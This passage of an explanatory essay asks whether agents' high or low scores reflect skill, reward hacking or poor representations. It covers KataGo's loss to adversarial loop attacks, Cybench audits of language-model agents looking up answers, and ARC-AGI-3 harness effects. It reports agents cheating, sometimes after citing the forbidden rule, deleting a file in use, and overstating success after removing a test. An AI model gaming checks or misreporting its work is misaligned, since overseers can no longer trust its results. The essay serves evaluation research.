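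A correlation of 0.63 corresponds to about 40% of the variation in scores, which is a lot for such a crude comparison. It is evidence against the idea that strong Atari agents generally succeed by looking at things people would ignore. It doesn't rule out shortcuts, though, because the Pong agents that followed their opponent's paddle also had maps that looked sensible to people. And an agreement of 0.32 after training still allows for large differences between agents and people.

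Guo and colleagues collected 100 screens from each of several games, taken just before the agent lost a life. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent's maps on these screens were more human-like than usual. In one example, the map highlighted the ghost and the agent ran into it anyway, which suggests a poor decision rather than a missing feature. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps were less human-like than usual, and the agent's map did not highlight an enemy that an expert would have looked at. Low scores on the two games therefore need different remedies.

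### Strange moves that won

The strongest cases of real skill come from games whose reward leaves nothing to exploit. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played the champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game in which two players surround territory with stones. Its 37th move in the second game was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn from childhood to make this move only on the third or fourth line. David Silver, who was in Seoul with the team, recalls in Dharna and colleagues' collection that some onlookers thought the operator had placed the stone by mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game.

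Something similar happened in poker in 2017, when a program called Libratus beat top professionals at two-player Texas Hold'em, partly by making *overbets*, which are bets far larger than the money already in the pot. Noam Brown, who led the team, remembers it betting around $10,000 into a pot of $100. Strong players associated such bets with beginners. The professionals lost even though the team gave them a log each evening of every hand Libratus had held that day, information that poker players normally never get.

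*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) explains why AlphaGo's move 37 deserves the credit it gets. The reward in Go is winning, which is what the designers wanted, so a strategy that wins more often is better by definition. The same is true of winning money in poker. When the reward might be wrong, a strategy that baffles experts could be a discovery or an exploit, and *MONA* adds that people may be unable to tell which.

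People have since learned from these programs, which is further evidence that the programs' skill is real. Professional poker players took up overbets, and Go players now study opening sequences that a later version of AlphaGo found by playing itself. Dharna and colleagues also cite a 2023 study which found that people's play had improved since these programs appeared. By contrast, circling the lagoon as the agent did in CoastRunners would not make anyone a better racing driver. If people can adopt a strategy and win with it against opponents who have never played the program, the strategy can't depend on a flaw peculiar to the program's training.

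An agent trained on a correct reward can't hack the scoring rule, but it may still learn a poor representation. AlphaGo's successors also provide evidence of this.

### A superhuman program that loses to weak players

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. It learns by playing against itself and chooses each move by combining a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in *visits*, the number of positions it examines per move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its move in any position but could not see the network's parameters.

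The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, when the adversary was ahead under the official computer rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used about 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing in such positions and trained a new adversary, which lured KataGo into building a large loop-shaped group of stones and then captured it. The new adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Even with 10 million visits per move, a setting far beyond any human champion's level, KataGo lost 72% of the time.

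The adversary plays badly enough that amateurs beat it, yet it defeats a program that beats professionals. Expert players can carry out the same attack without a computer's help and win consistently against several superhuman programs, including KataGo. The defence is easy to explain to a novice.

KataGo still plays better moves than any person in the positions that arise between ordinary strong players. But no one could tell from its record that it misjudged loops, because opponents who play normally seldom build them. A program can have a real skill that people lack while missing something about the same game that beginners learn quickly.

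### A procedure for an unexplained high score

The experiments in this and earlier sections suggest five tests for an agent that scores far above people, listed roughly in order of the effort they take.

| Test | Exploited reward | Poor representation | Real skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the agent play | Points come from something no one wanted | Play often looks normal | Play serves the goal, perhaps in a strange way |
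| Score it by a measure it did not train on | Low, although the reward is high | High until conditions change | High |
| Make the task easier | Often no effect on the exploit | Score often falls | Score holds or rises |
| Remove a suspected cue | Little change unless the exploit needs the cue | Score falls sharply | Little change |
| Repair the fault and retrain | A corrected reward changes the behaviour | Varied training or better features cure the failure | There is no fault to repair |

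Watching an agent play takes little effort and would have exposed most of the exploits in the published collections, but it works badly for shortcuts and for strategies that no one understands yet. For example, onlookers who were watching carefully took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake.

A second measure addresses this by separating the reward the agent receives from what the designer wants. In AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments that DeepMind released in 2017, each environment has both a reward and a performance measure that the agent never sees. In a miniature boat race, for example, an agent can collect rewards by stepping back and forth over one checkpoint, while the hidden measure counts progress around the course. If the reward is high and the hidden measure is low, the reward is at fault. Farquhar and colleagues found this pattern in a language model that wrote tests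 for a program and then the program itself. Its reward rose during ordinary training, but its programs did badly on good tests that it had not written, because it had learned to write tests that almost any program would pass.

The hidden measure is only as good as the designer's idea of success. It is also little help in detecting shortcuts when the test conditions match those in training. In CoinRun, for example, an agent that runs to the right collects the coin in every standard level.

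Making the task easier tests whether an agent has the skill it seems to have. Someone who can cross a busy road can also cross an empty one. People should play the easier version too, as they did for HackAtari, because their scores show whether it is in fact easier. But an agent whose exploit depends on the part removed will also fail this test, so a fall in score must be interpreted alongside the first two results.

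Removing a cue is a more specific test, but any change to the screen may disrupt a network's play simply because it is new. One way to check is to change something equally noticeable that shouldn't matter. If only the change to the suspected cue affects performance, the evidence that the agent relies on that cue is much stronger.

Repairing the suspected fault and retraining the agent gives the best evidence for a diagnosis, as it did for the readable Pong agents, because the diagnosis must then predict an improvement and not just another failure. If a faulty reward caused the unwanted behaviour, correcting the reward should make it disappear. If the behaviour persists, either the diagnosis was wrong or the repair was incomplete, and this test can't show which.

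### The procedure applied to KataGo

Watching KataGo's ordinary games turns up nothing that looks like an exploit. The program wins by surrounding territory, which is how the rules define winning. KataGo trained only against itself, so games against other opponents serve as the second measure. It does extremely well against people and other programs, which is strong evidence of real skill, but it does terribly against the adversary.

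The adversary also provides the easier task, since an opponent that loses to amateurs ought to be easy to beat. KataGo's losses to it therefore point to something missing in how KataGo judges certain positions. Varying the stones inside the loop tests this further. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that use different inner shapes. The shapes make little difference to the best reply, and people handle them all without trouble, but programs that had learned to cope with one shape lost to another.

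Tseng and colleagues then tested three repairs. KataGo's developer had already made the first, by starting a small fraction of the program's practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions that contained loops. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further, using 8% of the computing power used for the defence, its win rate rose to 92%. A later adversary won 56% of games against a May 2024 version of KataGo that examined 65,536 positions per move.

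For the second repair, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. With a moderate amount of search, the final program beat nearly all the attackers from earlier rounds. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing power, still won 81% of games when the program used 512 visits, though it did worse against deeper search. The third repair replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and so might have difficulty recognising a long loop. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play at professional level instead, but it also lost to loop attacks.

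The procedure shows fairly clearly that KataGo's high score reflects real skill and that its reward is sound, but that the program represents one kind of shape badly. Tseng and colleagues reach much the same view, and write that the best programs fail to represent a feature "that amateur humans easily learn".

The failed repairs don't establish the cause of the weakness. Training on examples of loops taught the program to handle those loops but not loops in general. More examples, or more varied ones, might have been enough, or the training method might be unable to teach the general concept. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same weakness never exploits it. They consider it the likely remaining cause after ruling out the convolutional network, but they did not test it directly.

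It is also hard to tell whether the network lacks the feature or has it but uses it poorly. In another attack, which doesn't involve loops, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The network trained under this rule and receives an input marking the moves that the rule forbids, so a lack of information can't be the whole explanation. More search reduces losses to most of the attacks, which suggests that looking ahead can partly make up for a bad first judgement.

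The loops are better evidence of a difference between KataGo and people than the mere existence of an attack. People see the danger in the loops, but KataGo misses it even after training on thousands of examples. The existence of an attack shows less because Go is too complex for anyone to play perfectly, so every player has weaknesses. No one has trained a program for millions of moves against a frozen copy of a human champion, and such a program might well find a weak spot.

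Some cases stay ambiguous no matter how many tests a researcher runs. Diplodocus, a program from Meta, plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which seven players compete for control of Europe without talking to each other. When it played Germany, which people usually treat as a land power, it built a fleet and left its western border open to France. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked with the team, told Dharna and colleagues that this was extremely effective because most people playing France did not feel threatened by a fleet and did not attack. He thinks experts could raise their average results by copying it, but he dislikes the risk and does not play the full opening himself.

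If French players learned to attack, the strategy would presumably fail, as the Pong agents' play did when the opponent's paddle stopped moving. In that sense, Diplodocus relies on a habit that its opponents happened to have. But anticipating what other players will do is a large part of skill at Diplomacy, and a human expert who noticed the same habit would get credit for it. Whether the strategy counts as a shortcut depends on whether the designer wanted a program that beats today's players or one that would also beat players who had studied its play.

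## The same two causes in language-model agents

DQN began training with no knowledge of keys or ladders. A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, which mentions both many times. Its developers then train it further, partly with reinforcement learning. Once a harness lets it run commands, search the web or press buttons in a game, it is an agent in the same sense as DQN.

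A language model with this background can still hack its reward. Unlike the CoastRunners agent, which had only a score to guide it, a language model can usually explain that the point of a race is to finish it. But knowing what the designer wants does not by itself give an agent a reason to do it, and training may reward something else.

### Training on tasks that a program can check

Programming is a convenient subject for reinforcement learning because a computer can check the work. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, describes the usual arrangement. Developers build training tasks from real software projects and treat a passing set of tests as the reward for solving the task. In its simplest form, the reward is

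r = 1 if every test passes, and 0 otherwise

Passing the tests is a proxy for the program working. A model that copies the answer from somewhere gets the same reward as one that works it out, because the reward depends only on the finished code.

An invented example shows when copying a leaked answer earns more reward than honest work. Suppose honest work passes the tests on 90% of easy tasks and 5% of hard ones, and searching for a leaked answer succeeds 30% of the time on either kind. If half the tasks are hard, a model that always works honestly earns an average reward of 0.475, and one that always searches earns 0.3. The best policy works honestly on the easy tasks and searches on the hard ones, which earns 0.6. Training on such tasks would therefore favour a model that cheats only on the hard ones, so a check of its work on easy tasks would find no cheating.

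Gui found a similar pattern in frontier models, testing them on unseen problems in an environment that could not leak the answers. Nearly every model tried to recover the answer anyway, most often on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers.

If that is right, both causes contribute. The faulty reward during training taught the model to search for the answer, and it still does so in the sealed environment, where searching earns no reward, much as the CoinRun agent still ran to the end of the level after the coin had moved.

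However, the experiment doesn't establish where the habit came from. A model might have learned from its pretraining text that a project's files often contain answers, and looking for one takes little effort after honest work has failed. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train copies of one model with and without leaks and compare them on sealed tasks. Gui's account has some indirect support. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a study by Anthropic in August found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour, so such habits can at least spread beyond the tasks in which they were learned.

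### An audit of 22 models

The most detailed count comes from Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*. They tested 22 models from seven companies on 23 medium-difficulty security puzzles from the Cybench benchmark. In each puzzle, the agent has to break into a deliberately flawed program and retrieve a secret string. The agents could search the web, where people have published solutions to many such puzzles.

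Each model attempted every puzzle under three sets of instructions. The researchers checked the full record of each attempt using a language model, a program that looked for suspicious patterns, and a human reviewer for disputed cases. They counted an attempt as cheating if the agent looked for the solution to that particular puzzle or for the answer in the test's own software, but not if it only read about a general technique.

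| Instructions | Tasks with an attempt to cheat | Tasks passed | Tasks passed without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about cheating | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| A request to solve the puzzle legitimately | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| A list of forbidden actions and a warning of automatic failure | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

In the first row, cheating appears to have inflated the average score by about 15 percentage points. The corrected score of 26.1% may understate the models' true ability, though, because an agent that looked up a solution might have found it unaided. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 puzzles without any instructions about cheating, but only eight of those passes were clean. After a simple request not to cheat, it passed 20, all cleanly, so its original score of 19 was close to what it could do and its corrected score of eight was less than half of that.

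OpenAI's GPT-5.4 went from two clean passes to nine under the same request. Kouremetis and colleagues ran each combination only once and estimate that chance can shift a model's result by about four puzzles, but both of these changes are larger. The models had the skill, but many took the shorter route when no one had ruled it out.

The first row may not measure reward hacking, because the agents had a search tool and no rule against using it, and a person in the same position might reasonably look things up. The cheating in the last row is harder to excuse, because eight models passed at least one puzzle by cheating despite having an explicit list of forbidden actions. In seven cases the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it, which a misunderstanding of the task can't explain. Kouremetis and colleagues also cite a similar finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates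 AI models, that models exploiting its tests showed awareness that users would not want this.

The audit found no systematic relation between how capable a model was and how often it cheated. The only model that never tried to cheat, DeepSeek-R1-0528, also failed every puzzle in the first condition. Kouremetis and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute also saw no clear trend with capability in its own tests, and attributed much of the difference between models to the details of their alignment training.

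### Why the published rates disagree

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a reward-hacking test of 20 models, which measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rates, according to InternetUA, were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

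Models can reasonably be compared within this test because they all faced the same scenarios. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs, so rates vary widely even within one company. But the gap between the 0.8% and the 33.0% from the security audit is not evidence that cheating has almost disappeared, because different tests count different things, as the following figures show. The figures for METR and the two earlier Cybench audits come from Kouremetis and colleagues, and the last row comes from Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*.

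| Test | What it counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kouremetis and colleagues, no instructions | Any attempt to cheat | All tasks | 33.0% |
| The same | Passes that involved cheating | All passes | 37.1% |
| Meerkat, an earlier audit of Cybench | Passes that involved cheating | All passes | 3.4% |
| CAISI, a US government centre, on Cybench | Cheating in the logs | All logs | About 0.3% |
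| METR, general tasks | Reward hacking | All runs | 0.7% |
| METR, research engineering tasks | Reward hacking | All runs | Over 30% |
| Gray Swan | Runs with cheating | All runs, averaged by scenario | 0.8% to 62.8% |
| Zhang | Severe cases of overselling success | Real coding sessions | About 2% |

An agent's cheating rate can vary severalfold depending on how researchers define it. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, tries to cheat on 30, and passes 40, 10 of them by cheating. Its cheating rate is 30% as the share of tasks on which it tried to cheat, 25% as the share of passes that involved cheating, and 10% as the share of all tasks that it passed by cheating.

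Different denominators don't explain all of the variation between studies, because the Meerkat audit and Kouremetis and colleagues both report the share of Cybench passes that involved cheating, and their figures differ by a factor of eleven. The two studies tested different models. Kouremetis and colleagues also counted a search as cheating if it included the name of the puzzle or its competition, even if the agent never opened a solution, and their first condition lacked the warnings that other tests may include by default.

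Definitions also differ in what they count as cheating. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one of Gray Swan's cases, in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a file that another team was still using. Deleting the file was at least careless, but it is a different kind of failure from copying an answer. Zhang counted cases from ordinary use, such as an agent that reported converting a set of tests after it had deleted one it could not convert.

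How often an agent cheats also depends on what it has just seen, which a single percentage for a model leaves out. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents worked on problems with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing the team accept a teammate's cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were still more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of them did, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one.

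Finally, someone has to spot the cheating. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, reports on a test that Meta built from 169 records of AI agents doing research. A typical record ran to more than a million characters and contained only one dishonest command. Models had to find the exact commands, and Meta graded them by

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of their accusations that were correct and R is the share of dishonest commands that they found. The best model scored about 65 out of 100, which is what a detector would get if it found 55% of the commands and was right in 80% of its accusations. Deciding whether a run contains any cheating is easier than locating the command, so counts of dishonest runs are probably more accurate than this. Kouremetis and colleagues still found that their model judge overlooked cheating in long records, which is why they added the other checks.

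One remedy is to plant loopholes that a program can monitor. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this for a set of programming tasks, so neither people nor language models have to judge whether an agent exploited a loophole. However, this method counts only exploits of the planted loopholes.

### ARC-AGI-3

Low scores have been harder to explain than inflated ones. The best example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a grid, receives no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. Early scores for frontier models were very low. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

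The score compares the player's number of actions with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines the baseline for each level as the median number of actions among people who completed it. People who failed the level don't affect the median, so the baseline is stronger than an average person. OpenAI estimates from the records of play that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

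By July 2026 the record was 7.8%, held by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's failure at simple puzzles was surprising because it had finished long commercial games such as Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI reviewed its attempts and found a reason other than the natural guess, that it could not form a working picture of an unfamiliar game.

### What the harness discarded

A language model's weights don't change while it plays, so whatever it learns about a game has to be in the text it receives. Its choice of action at move t is

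aₜ = π(cₜ; θ)

where θ stands for the weights, which training has fixed, and cₜ is the *context*, all the text that the harness passes to the model at that move. A model can misunderstand a game because θ gives it poor features or because something important is missing from cₜ.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two gaps in the model's context. ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol still had its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again for each move. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also began to drop the oldest moves.

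Suppose a model has a 90% chance of working out a game's rule correctly each time it tries, and a level needs 20 correct moves. If it works the rule out once and remembers it, it has a 90% chance of applying the right rule throughout. If it has to work the rule out again before every move, and each attempt is independent, the chance falls to 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

OpenAI kept the reasoning in the context and, instead of deleting old moves, used *compaction*, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. The weights were the same in both tests, so a lack of learned features can't explain the difference.

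ARC Prize later found similar gaps, which matters because OpenAI had an interest in a harness that raised its own score. ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features that each company designed for its own models. In September, on games that ARC Prize does not publish, GPT-6 Astra's best score with the standard harness was 62.7%, at the highest reasoning setting. With the adapter, it scored 98.6% at that setting and 99.9% at a lower one.

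The December results show the same pattern. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapter, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists it at 97.72%, which is probably an adapter score, since the table's figures for the other two models match their adapter scores.

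Which part of the adapter matters most is less clear. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning setting. With the adapter, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%, even with the setting at "none", where there is presumably little private reasoning to keep. Much of the improvement may therefore come from preserving the rest of the conversation.

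### Which harness is fairer

ARC Prize defends its standard harness by arguing that it gives every company's model the same simple interface, and that a truly general AI should be able to cope with it. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, told The Decoder that letting companies use their own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but that he could accept this if the settings and costs were clearly reported.

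The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. Human testers remember why they made their last move, and would probably do badly if they didn't. The match isn't perfect, since people in ARC Prize's tests had no scratch pad and can't recall their earlier thoughts word for word. But models tested with the standard harness lack this memory of their reasoning, so a low score is weak evidence about how well they understand the games.

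Writing good notes is arguably a skill in itself, and a model that needs its private reasoning may have learned to depend on something a designer might take away. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the standard harness, which deletes it, changes the conditions they trained under, much as HackAtari did for Atari agents. But the people who played HackAtari faced the same changes as the agents, while ARC Prize's human testers could still remember their earlier thoughts.

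Memory doesn't account for all the progress since March, because the models have improved as well as the software around them. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, almost four times the previous record, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed this result to stronger logical reasoning. Later models have scored far higher still with the standard harness.

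### How well the models represent the games

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has learned how a game works, it plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need more actions than people even when they won. Reward hacking is an unlikely explanation for these scores, because the models have no information about how ARC Prize will score them, and the way to do well is to finish levels in few actions.

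ARC Prize also points to the notes Astra wrote for itself, which recorded objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans in a compact shorthand it invented as it went along. These notes are better evidence of a useful representation than an importance map, because they state relations between objects and the model used them to choose its moves. But they are text in the context, and they don't reveal which features the network computes internally. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, calls the ability impressive and says the key question is how robust it is. Small changes to each game, like those in HackAtari, would help answer that.

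Other models remain very uneven. In ARC Prize's results, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that don't require interaction, and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 61.3% and 2.82%. These gaps resemble DQN's. The smaller models may represent unfamiliar games badly, but they might also explore poorly, lose track of long plans or write inadequate notes.

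*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that gave a modest model better memory. Frieder compressed an open-weight model to run on a single graphics card. The agent tests guesses about a game with short runs of actions, then saves the confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files it can reopen later. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games. Frieder credits many design choices together, including further reinforcement learning for one of the entries, so we can't tell from the score how much the files helped.

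The evidence is therefore stronger for reward hacking than for poor representations. Researchers have read through language-model agents' records and counted the exploits, and in some cases the agent acknowledged the rule it was breaking. It is still uncertain how often this happens in ordinary use, and how much of it comes from the reward in training. For poor representations, the evidence is mostly a low score and a plausible explanation for it. The explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol's score was at least partly wrong, and the mistake came to light only because someone changed the harness while keeping the weights fixed. The same check on Inkling 2 Small would be a sensible start. If its score stayed near 3% with its reasoning and history intact, poor features would be a more likely explanation, but researchers would still have to look inside the network or retrain it to confirm this.
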